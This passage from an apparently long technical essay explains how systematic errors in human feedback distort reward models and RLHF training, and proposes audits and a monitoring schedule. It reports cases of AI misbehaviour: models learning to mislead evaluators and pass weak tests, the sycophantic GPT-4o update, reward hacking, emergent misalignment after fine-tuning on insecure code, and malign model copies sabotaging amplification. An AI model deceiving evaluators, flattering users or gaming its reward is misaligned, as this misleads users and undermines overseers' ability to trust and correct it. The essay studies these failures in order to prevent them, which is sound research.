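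Revel and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. After training, this still happened in 26% of pairs, and in 8% of all pairs the earlier version had agreed with the human label and the later one didn't. GPT-4 Turbo's own marks for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured the same answer as the human label in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with people, but in only 34% of those where neither did. (These figures leave out pairs in which it rated the two answers alike.)

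One possible explanation is that many of those human labels were wrong. Another is that the two AI models share a bias, since they probably learned from much of the same text. Many pairs were also close calls, and GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. Developers can't use SEAL to tell which explanation is right, because it takes the human labels as the standard, but they can use it to find pairs worth sending to an expert.

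To test whether a feature itself changes the reward, the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. After the rewording, the reward model agreed with the human label on 71% of pairs, down three percentage points. Only a change of tone had a clear effect. When the rewording made a preferred answer less positive, or a rejected answer more positive, the odds that the reward model would stop agreeing with the human label rose by 12% or 13%.

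SEAL needs a trained reward model, preferably with an earlier version for comparison, and a language model that can mark features consistently. Revel and colleagues found that some marks changed when they used a different language model. Someone also has to draw up the list of features. If copying isn't on the list, SEAL won't find it, and its effect may show up under a related feature such as eloquence.

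### Tracing a bias to individual labels

Once a developer suspects a particular bias, influence functions can help find the labels responsible. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on a small validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. For a label i, the influence is

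−(∇L)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the direction of parameter change that makes the model fit label i worse, ∇L is the corresponding direction for the whole validation set, and H describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

The validation set determines which bias the method targets. To detect a preference for longer answers, Min and colleagues collected 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred a concise, helpful answer. To detect a preference for flattery, they collected 171 in which people had preferred an objective answer. They then planted errors in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer won, and in the other 4.17% so that the more flattering answer won.

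They scored the method by how often a randomly chosen planted error had a higher influence than a randomly chosen untouched label. This happened 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods and 50% for guessing. At the same rate of false alarms, the method also caught more of the planted errors than GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

A score of 80% still produces many false alarms when errors are rare. If the influences of planted errors and sound labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches a third of the planted errors will flag about 5% of the sound labels. Because sound labels far outnumber errors, about two in three flags would be mistaken. The method is therefore better suited to choosing labels for a person to review than to deleting them automatically.

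Min and colleagues also applied the length test to Anthropic's original labels. They asked people to judge again the 100 comparisons whose labels the test flagged most strongly, along with 100 random ones.

| New verdict | 100 most strongly flagged | 100 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Original label right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

Reviewing flagged labels found more than three times as many errors as reviewing random ones. The validation set may have caused some of the 38 wrong flags. The concise answer always wins in that set, so a label that correctly favours a longer answer can look harmful. The reviewers could also share the original labellers' tastes, in which case the true number of errors would be higher.

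This approach needs relatively little checked data. Validation sets of only 50 comparisons worked well, but they have to resemble the training data. With a validation set from a different collection, the score for detecting length bias fell from 80% to 62%. Testing several suspicions is also fairly quick once the main preparation is done. For 100,000 labels, the preparation took about 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

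Min and colleagues also used influence to work out how a labeller's priorities differed from an expert's. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who both judged answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but gave these qualities different weights. They adjusted Bob's weights by comparing the labels that helped the reward model match Alice's choices with those that hurt. This raised his agreement with her by 15.8%. The simulation did not allow for disagreement about how correct an answer is, which may occur among real labellers.

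Influence functions would miss a bias that nobody built a validation set to detect. They would also miss a bias that the validation set itself contains, because labels that repeat the validation set's mistakes would appear helpful.

### Changing the tone of an answer

Experiments on labellers can show more directly what sways them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

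Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when answers sounded more assertive. They underestimated the share of answers containing a factual error by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 points for answers with no special instruction and 22 points for assertive ones. More assertive answers also tended to get higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, but that alone doesn't show a bias, because better answers may be more assertive.

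The usual quality checks gave little sign of trouble. In the study's first round, the crowdworkers passed more than 97% of the attention checks and agreed well with each other, though less on factual errors than on anything else. However, the attention checks that showed an answer to the wrong question exposed a different weakness. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge factuality separately. A bad overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts.

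Hosking and colleagues needed their own checks because the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. A developer could avoid this problem by writing a cautious and an assertive version of the same answer, with identical facts, and showing them to different people at random. If the two groups report different numbers of factual errors, tone is affecting their judgement. This test needs no trusted labels, but it wouldn't show which group is closer to the truth. It also wouldn't work for overall preference, where a reader may reasonably care about tone.

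### What labellers believe about the model

Labels can also depend on what labellers think the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who believes the car drives perfectly may sensibly prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff.

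To see whether such beliefs affect labels, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had watched the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015).

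The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers excluded many of the original 259 participants, which left 46 people in each group, and analysed only the answers that people said they were extremely confident about. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs can shift labels, but weak evidence of how large the shift would be for someone comparing chatbot answers.

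A whole workforce can easily share a belief of this kind, because contractors read the same instructions and see the same outputs. Their labels would then agree, and each label would make sense given what the person believed. A developer can test for this by telling randomly chosen groups of contractors different things about the model's abilities and comparing their labels. As with tone, the test needs no trusted answers, but it reveals only the effect of the beliefs the developer thought to vary.

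Correcting a labeller's false belief may not always improve the labels, either. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with dangerous squares, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated labeller thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, it did best with a labeller who knew this. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, it did better with a labeller who wrongly thought it never did than with one who knew the true rate.

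## Watching for divergence while the model is being trained

Labelling that passes every check before training can still go wrong during it, because training changes the answers that labellers see. The model learns to give more of the answers that score well, including any kind that labellers overrate, so a mistake that once affected one answer in a hundred can end up affecting most of them.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

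The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a chatbot write n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's answers are good, 69% are poor, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that labellers rate them above the good ones, as does the reward model trained on their ratings. The chance that none of the n answers is a persuasive wrong one is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that all of them are poor is 0.69ⁿ, which gives the following results.

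| Answers to choose from | Winner is good | Winner is poor | Winner is wrong but persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

Selecting the highest-rated answer from up to about ten helps a great deal. With more answers to choose from, the ratings keep rising, but selection mostly favours answers that the labellers mistakenly rate highly. A sample of 100 of the chatbot's original answers, taken as a check, would contain one persuasive wrong answer on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none.

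Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. A flaw confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. They also looked for such failures in public collections of real answers to maths, science, coding and other questions, and found few, all in code generation. These collections held 32 answers per question, too few to reveal much about a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand. The example above is a bad case because it assumes that labellers' mistakes put an answer at the very top of the ranking. When errors only add bell-curve noise to the scores, choosing among more answers keeps helping.

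Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of picking from a list, but it has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.) Training multiplies the probability of each answer by

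e^(r / c)

where r is the answer's score and c is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose padding adds half a point to an answer's score, and padded answers are otherwise like the rest. With c = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the odds of a padded answer grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If 1% of answers were padded at the start, 60% would be at the end. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but it can still go a long way. Choosing the best of 256 answers shifts the distribution of answers by about 4.5 nats, a standard unit for the distance between two distributions. Ziegler and colleagues let the models that continued stories move 6 or 10.

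A slight preference can therefore have a large effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training turns a slight skew towards longer answers into a dramatic one. It also cites an estimate that a preference for longer answers would, by itself, reproduce about 57% of people's choices in two public collections of comparisons. Some of that preference is probably justified, because longer answers can be more complete.

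A developer can estimate the direction of the shift in advance. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user states a mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of n answers, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others. The average can mislead under strong optimisation, because a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh it. The size of the shift is harder to predict, which is a reason to keep measuring during training. In studies that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, how much models exaggerated a bias varied with model capacity, dataset size and training length.

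### Test items that go stale

The quality checks that Scale ran for OpenAI in 2019 used hidden test items made from the original GPT-2's answers. At first nobody could tell these items from ordinary work, but Ziegler and colleagues note that the difference became visible as training changed the model. By the end, the ordinary summaries mostly copied whole sentences, which the test items hardly ever did. A freelancer who noticed could judge the test items carefully, rush the rest and still pass every check. The items also no longer tested how well someone judged copied summaries.

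To remedy this, the developer can draw new test items from the current model for every batch of labels, have trusted people label them, and keep some of the old items too. If labellers' accuracy falls on the new items but holds on the old, the model's answers have probably become harder to judge. If it falls on both, something has probably changed among the labellers, such as their workload or who is on the team. To stop the old items from standing out, the developer can mix ordinary answers from earlier versions of the model into each batch. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar in their progress checks, which showed labellers two answers from the original model and two from the current one. The developer can also train a simple classifier to separate test items from ordinary work. If it succeeds, labellers may be able to tell them apart too.

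Labellers' standards can shift as the model's answers change. An earlier version of the 2019 project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the model's new output. Comparing two answers avoids some of this drift, because the labeller judges both by the same standard. But if both answers come from the current model, the comparison can't show whether the model has got worse, so some comparisons should include an answer from a fixed earlier version.

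Collecting labels in batches, as OpenAI did in 2020, leaves time for these checks. The reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, and labellers then judge the new answers.

### The run with a reversed reward

The worst feedback in the 2019 project came from a software bug. The researchers were training a model to continue stories in a positive and happy way, and had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low. A code change then reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from ordinary language, and the two changes together kept the text fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

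This is a pure case of below-chance feedback, because more accurate labellers make the result worse. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they were correct. The developer has to check the reward at the point where the training program receives it. Ten pairs of answers with an obvious winner would be enough. A reward that scored at random would get all ten backwards only once in 1,024 tries, so ten reversals would almost certainly mean there was a bug.

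Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the assembly line can pull to stop production. It would have let any labeller halt the run. This works only if labellers see the model's latest output during training and the system responds to them at once. An automatic limit is a useful backup. A program that sampled the output every few minutes and stopped the run when explicit text passed some small percentage would have worked even if everyone was asleep.

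### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The reversed reward produced obviously bad text. A more worrying possibility is that training on human judgements makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence of this from two tasks.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. In a pilot study, people had checked such programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

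They then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

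| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to 42%, which is worse than flipping a coin. They put in no less effort, using their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Models trained on correctness itself gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

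Evaluators' comments helped explain what had changed. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers could be misled in the same way.

Other researchers later examined the study's code and found problems that the paper had not mentioned. On the question task, the software cut each passage so short that about 88% of questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models scored answers without access to the passage. Since the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models had no passage to check its answers against, training could teach it little except to sound convincing.

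They repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose instead of falling, reaching about 70% after training, compared with about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

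Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the passage on purpose, because a person with three minutes can't check a long text either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they never prompted the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so.

Hurried labellers judge answers without checking the source passage, so a reward computed without it is a fair way to imitate one kind of bad labelling. But a developer would normally make sure that the model could read the passage. The re-examination also covered only one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. It found milder flaws in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test whether fixing these flaws would change the result.

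The human results still show that optimisation can push evaluators below chance when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-run project. The most useful lesson for monitoring is to measure approval and correctness separately, because a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress in all three settings. It also helps to check before a run that the model, the reward model and the labellers each have the information they need to recognise a correct answer.

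### Labellers who trust the model too much

Labellers can become less reliable even if the model learns no persuasive tricks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 British freelancers 48 difficult questions each, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

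The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. That was weak evidence, since they were non-experts with 20 minutes and the important facts were often hard to find. Experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of its suggestions would have pointed people towards the right answer.

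The participants were not specialists, and the researchers warn that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the checking method is better. GPT-4 is also an old model. But labellers have more reason to defer to a model that is right more often. Someone who always accepts the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time will match 95% of the trusted labels without catching any of the model's mistakes, and their accuracy will rise whenever the model's does.

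A developer should therefore track how many of the model's wrong answers labellers catch, as well as their overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues asked labellers for a first guess before showing them the model's answer, but this wasn't enough. A better test is to have some labellers research the question without seeing the model's answer. If these labellers are right more often than the others on questions the model gets wrong, the others are deferring too much to the model.

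### The GPT-4o update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it very sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed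 too much attention to short-term feedback.

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer is honestly recording that they liked it. But OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so the click is a wrong label for what the company wanted, and the error runs in a predictable direction. Feedback on ChatGPT conversations may be especially prone to this error because users are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement most in that situation, because they may share a mistaken belief that the question contains.

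The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, a team found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back more often. In both accounts, people noticed the problem before release and the decision-makers gave more weight to the ratings. OpenAI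 has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### A monitoring schedule

Problems can also grow too slowly for any single test to catch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it kept rising in later models. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same task. The habit spread to conversations that didn't use the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

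OpenAI found the cause by comparing the rewards for answers with and without the feature, and by tracking how often the feature appeared during training. The same method would work for labellers' errors, and both steps take little enough effort to repeat often. The schedule below combines them with tests on trusted items. Its thresholds are starting points that a developer should adjust to the stakes.

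| When | What to measure | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Before every run, and after any change to the code | The reward for 20 pairs with an obvious winner, taken from the training program itself | More than two wrong verdicts |
| Every few minutes, automatically | The share of answers with forbidden content | Any rise above a limit set in advance |
| Several times a day, automatically | The rates of length, copying, agreement with the user and other suspected shortcuts, and the reward each one earns | A rate that doubles, until an expert has compared new answers with old ones |
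| At every saved version of the model | Labellers' approval and trusted correctness on the same answers, including at least 100 wrong ones | Approval that rises while correctness falls, or a clear rise in the share of wrong answers that labellers accept |
| With every batch of labels | Labellers' accuracy on 80 fresh trusted items from each slice | Accuracy reliably below chance, or a large fall that a second sample confirms |
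| Before release | Long, open-ended use by experts who haven't seen the user ratings | A specific objection that nobody has investigated |

The sample sizes leave some margin for chance variation. With 100 wrong answers at each version, a rise in the false-positive rate from 45% to 65%, about the size that Wen and colleagues reported, is 2.9 standard errors. Ten batches with five slices each make 50 tests, so the Bonferroni correction sets a threshold of 0.1% for each. With 80 items, a slice therefore counts as below chance if labellers get 25 or fewer right. This would catch labelling that is right 25% of the time in about nine batches out of ten, and labelling that is right 30% of the time in about two out of three.

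Waiting for accuracy to fall below 50% would be too lenient, because errors can do more harm than noise even when accuracy is well above that level. A fall from 80% to 60% between two batches is 2.8 standard errors. That isn't conclusive across 50 tests, but it justifies pausing while experts label a second sample. The developer should also keep every saved version that passed its checks, so that stopping a run loses only the work done since the last saved version.

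The correctness measure should use tests or judgements that the model never trains against. In the programming experiment, the full benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, and these exposed incorrect programs that evaluators had accepted. For tasks without such tests, experts should judge some answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and they need much more time than labellers get. A model can also learn what its graders like in ways that these measurements miss, which is relevant to whether its errors could become malign.

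Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. Labellers should be able to pause a training run without asking permission, and the person who decides whether to resume it should not be responsible for the release date.

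## Judging whether the errors could make the trained system malign

A developer who finds a systematic error has to decide how serious it is. An error that gives the model an aim of its own could do far more harm than one that teaches it to waste people's time with padded answers, and the model would become more dangerous as it grew more capable. In 2021, Christiano expected ordinary labelling errors to make systems worse at their work without making them malign.

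### Why most errors don't add up to a goal

A system pursuing an outcome tends to make choices that favour that outcome across many different questions, and it looks for another method when one stops working. Most labelling errors don't produce this pattern.

Suppose a model judging transit contracts has learned to favour cost estimates with more decimal places, and this habit pushes each decision one unit towards the builder with the more precise estimate. If builders A and B each give the more precise estimate in about half of 1,000 contracts, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a net push of around 30 units towards one of them. A system whose goal was for builder A to win would push 1,000 units towards A. If the developer rounded every estimate to the nearest million, the decimal habit would have no effect, but a system with that goal could still bias its assessment of the delivery dates.

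Christiano concluded that most of H's errors wouldn't contribute to large-scale goal-directed behaviour, but he didn't explain why. This example is one way to fill in the reasoning. It also shows that the amount of harm is a poor guide to whether a system is benign. If builder A's estimates were always more precise, A could win every contract because of the habit. That would be a serious failure, but rounding the estimates would still end it.

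### The 1% calculation

Christiano had made a more exact argument in 2016, about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose an overseer scores each action between 0 and 1, but fails 1% of the time and gives a score that may be completely wrong. The expected score of an action a is

0.99 · r(a) + 0.01 · b(a)

where r(a) is the score the action deserves and b(a) is the average score it gets when the overseer fails. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the failures change the expected score by at most 0.01. A disastrous action that deserves 0 can expect at most 0.01, even if the overseer gives it full marks at every failure. A decent action that deserves 0.8 can expect at least 0.792. A model that maximises its expected score will therefore avoid the disaster. At worst it will choose an action that deserves about 0.01 less than the best one available.

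The argument holds only if scores have an upper limit. If a failing overseer could award 1,000 points, the disastrous action could have an expected score of 10, higher than any other action's. The formula for InstructGPT's reward model sets no such limit, so a developer who wants this protection has to add one.

The 1% error rate must also hold for each action separately. If the overseer always fails on one kind of action, the model can earn the highest reward by choosing that kind every time, however rare it was when the developer measured the overseer's accuracy. This is how the chatbot's rare but persuasive wrong answers won so often in the earlier example. A developer who has measured only an overall error rate of 1% therefore can't yet rely on the calculation. It works best for random errors, which are the less worrying kind.

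The calculation also does not cover imitation. A model that copies an overseer who acts badly 1% of the time will act badly about 1% of the time. Christiano allowed that developers might need extra protection even with reinforcement learning, because real training never finds the best behaviour exactly.

### When failures compound

Amplification combines many judgements into one, which creates more opportunities for failure. If each of n copies fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten copies, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

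Compounding failures are a bigger threat to benignness than to accuracy. If one copy of the model overestimates the cost of track, the total is somewhat too high, and another copy's underestimate may offset the error. But a malign copy could mislead H by falsifying the one claim on which everything else depends.

Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* as a remedy. Suppose each copy works against its users with probability ε and is otherwise benign.

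1. Start three copies independently on the same question.
2. Let them discuss it, then have each one propose an action.
3. Have each copy vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With ε = 1%, the possibilities are as follows.

| Malign copies among the three | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | A good action |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on whether the benign copies recognise a good proposal |
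| Two or three | 0.03% | Probably a bad action |

If the benign copies couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, a lone malign copy would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%. If they let its proposal through one time in ten, the rate would fall to about 0.3%. If they always rejected it, the rate would be 0.03%.

A developer would alternate these votes with rounds of amplification. Suppose each round combines ten copies, which multiplies a small failure rate by about ten. Starting from 1%, a perfect vote reduces the rate to 0.03% and the round raises it to 0.3%. Another vote and round bring it to about 0.03%. But starting from 5%, the vote reduces the rate to 0.7% and the round raises it to 7%, so the system gets worse. In this example, the failure rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%.

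Christiano listed several other conditions. Benign copies must be able to agree on one answer when several are acceptable. On a long task they need a shared plan, because if each has its own, choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that copy. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer malign copy could propose something with a flaw the others can't see.

The vote also relies on copies failing independently. Like a majority vote among labellers, it fails more often than a single copy would on any input where each copy usually fails.

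### Inputs that make people fail reliably

Christiano called an input of this kind an attack. It might be an argument so persuasive that nearly anyone who read it would stop cooperating with the rest of the group. If ten copies of the same person were shown the argument, all ten would then stop cooperating. He uses the term *security amplification* for making a group harder to attack than any one of its members.

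His main idea was to keep any one copy from seeing the whole input. To process a suspicious sentence, one copy would learn only that it contained a list of words. Other copies would each look at one word and answer questions about it. Further copies would work out the grammar, then the meaning, from those answers. Similarly, a copy might judge whether an argument's conclusion follows from two premises without reading the passage that made the argument moving.

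The reasoning relies on a measure of how hard a question is to find. Christiano defines a question's complexity as −log μ, where μ is the probability that someone generating questions at random, with no wish to cause trouble, would produce it. With a base-2 logarithm, a question that turns up once in a million samples has a complexity of about 20 bits.

1. H divides each question into simpler ones, until the pieces are too simple to divide further.
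2. Suppose the simplest attack on a person is more complex than any of these final pieces.
3. The group can then divide an attack into pieces that are individually harmless.
4. Anyone who wants to attack the group needs something more complex than an attack on one person.
5. The developer trains a model to imitate the group, forms a new group from copies of that model, and repeats the process.

The pieces of a question can be simpler than the question itself because many questions share them. For example, someone might need the date of an event to decide whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If H divides each question into 16 pieces, Christiano's estimate requires each piece to leave out about five bits of information about the original question.

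He thought a developer could partly test the second step. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year, and deliberately searching for attacks could be equivalent to checking many more random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

Breaking up tasks can make the results worse. A group will translate a French sentence badly if no member may read the whole sentence. A group can also misbehave even when every member means well. One copy might work out what a user values and another might calculate which action best serves those values, and together they would pursue a goal that nobody approved. Christiano later wrote that this way of dividing tasks couldn't work by itself, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

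Ordinary labelling errors resemble a mild attack, since a feature such as length or a confident tone leads many labellers to the same mistake. The labellers still want to help, so their judgements are worse but not hostile. Some defences against deliberate attacks might also work against these errors. For example, a person who checks one factual claim in isolation can't be swayed by how thorough the whole answer looks.

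### What a model might infer about its labellers

Collman was not satisfied by Christiano's reply in 2021. He accepted that he had been picturing an isolated person rather than a managed process. But he still worried that, while developers want to convey a standard to the model, they actually convey the output of people trying to apply it, and that the pattern of those people's mistakes may reveal what they are like.

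Suppose labellers check short answers carefully, skim long ones, and get less careful towards the end of a shift. A model could predict their labels with a rule about length and time of day, or by representing a bored person who is paid to judge answers and would rather be doing something else. Both approaches fit the training data, but they could produce different outputs on a new question, particularly one that gave the bored person a chance to do what they would rather be doing.

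Collman's other example was a labeller who would like to use the system for some greater good but gives honest answers to avoid being removed from the project. He argued that such a person is already partly deceptive, so learning from them seems unsafe. He also doubted that H could avoid making value judgements, because anyone who can write a free-form answer makes a value judgement each time they choose what to include. He added that the worry might turn out to be unfounded.

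Christiano thought the labellers' motives were a small part of the problem. He was more concerned that a model's heavily optimised outputs could cause H to behave malignly. He expected outputs that powerful to cause trouble in the outside world too.

Wen and colleagues' experiments, though flawed, give Christiano's concern some support. Optimised answers misled some evaluators, but those evaluators were still trying to judge correctly, and nothing suggested that the answers had changed what the evaluators wanted. It remains unclear whether outputs can turn H against the developer.

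Collman's concern depends on judgements being able to carry information about the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with AI judges. The researchers gave a judge a hidden trait, for example by instructing it to love elephants, and had it score a student model's lists of numbers or invented words. They then measured whether the student's preferences had moved towards the animal the judge favoured, and found that a judge's scores can pass its hidden traits to the student.

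The judge in the main experiment was the same model the student started from. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) also used two instances of one model, because earlier work had found stronger transfer when the two models share an architecture. A human labeller does not share an architecture with the model. The scores may carry a signal that only a near-copy of the judge can pick up, so these experiments show that Collman's mechanism is possible, but not that it works between people and models.

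### Emergent misalignment

Some evidence on this question comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples. In 6,000 examples, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

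Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that because the requests gave the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure code, the training did not teach the models bad intentions.

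The control led to more misalignment than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with test questions worded like the classroom requests. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the ordinary questions. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either setting.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from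 its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

This comes close to the inference Collman feared, except that it involves a stock villain rather than the actual labeller. The classroom control is reassuring because, if a model responds to the intention its examples suggest, errors that look like haste or ignorance should do less to make it malign than errors that look like sabotage. Applying this to preference labels is an extrapolation, because clicking on an answer leaves much less evidence of intention than writing one.

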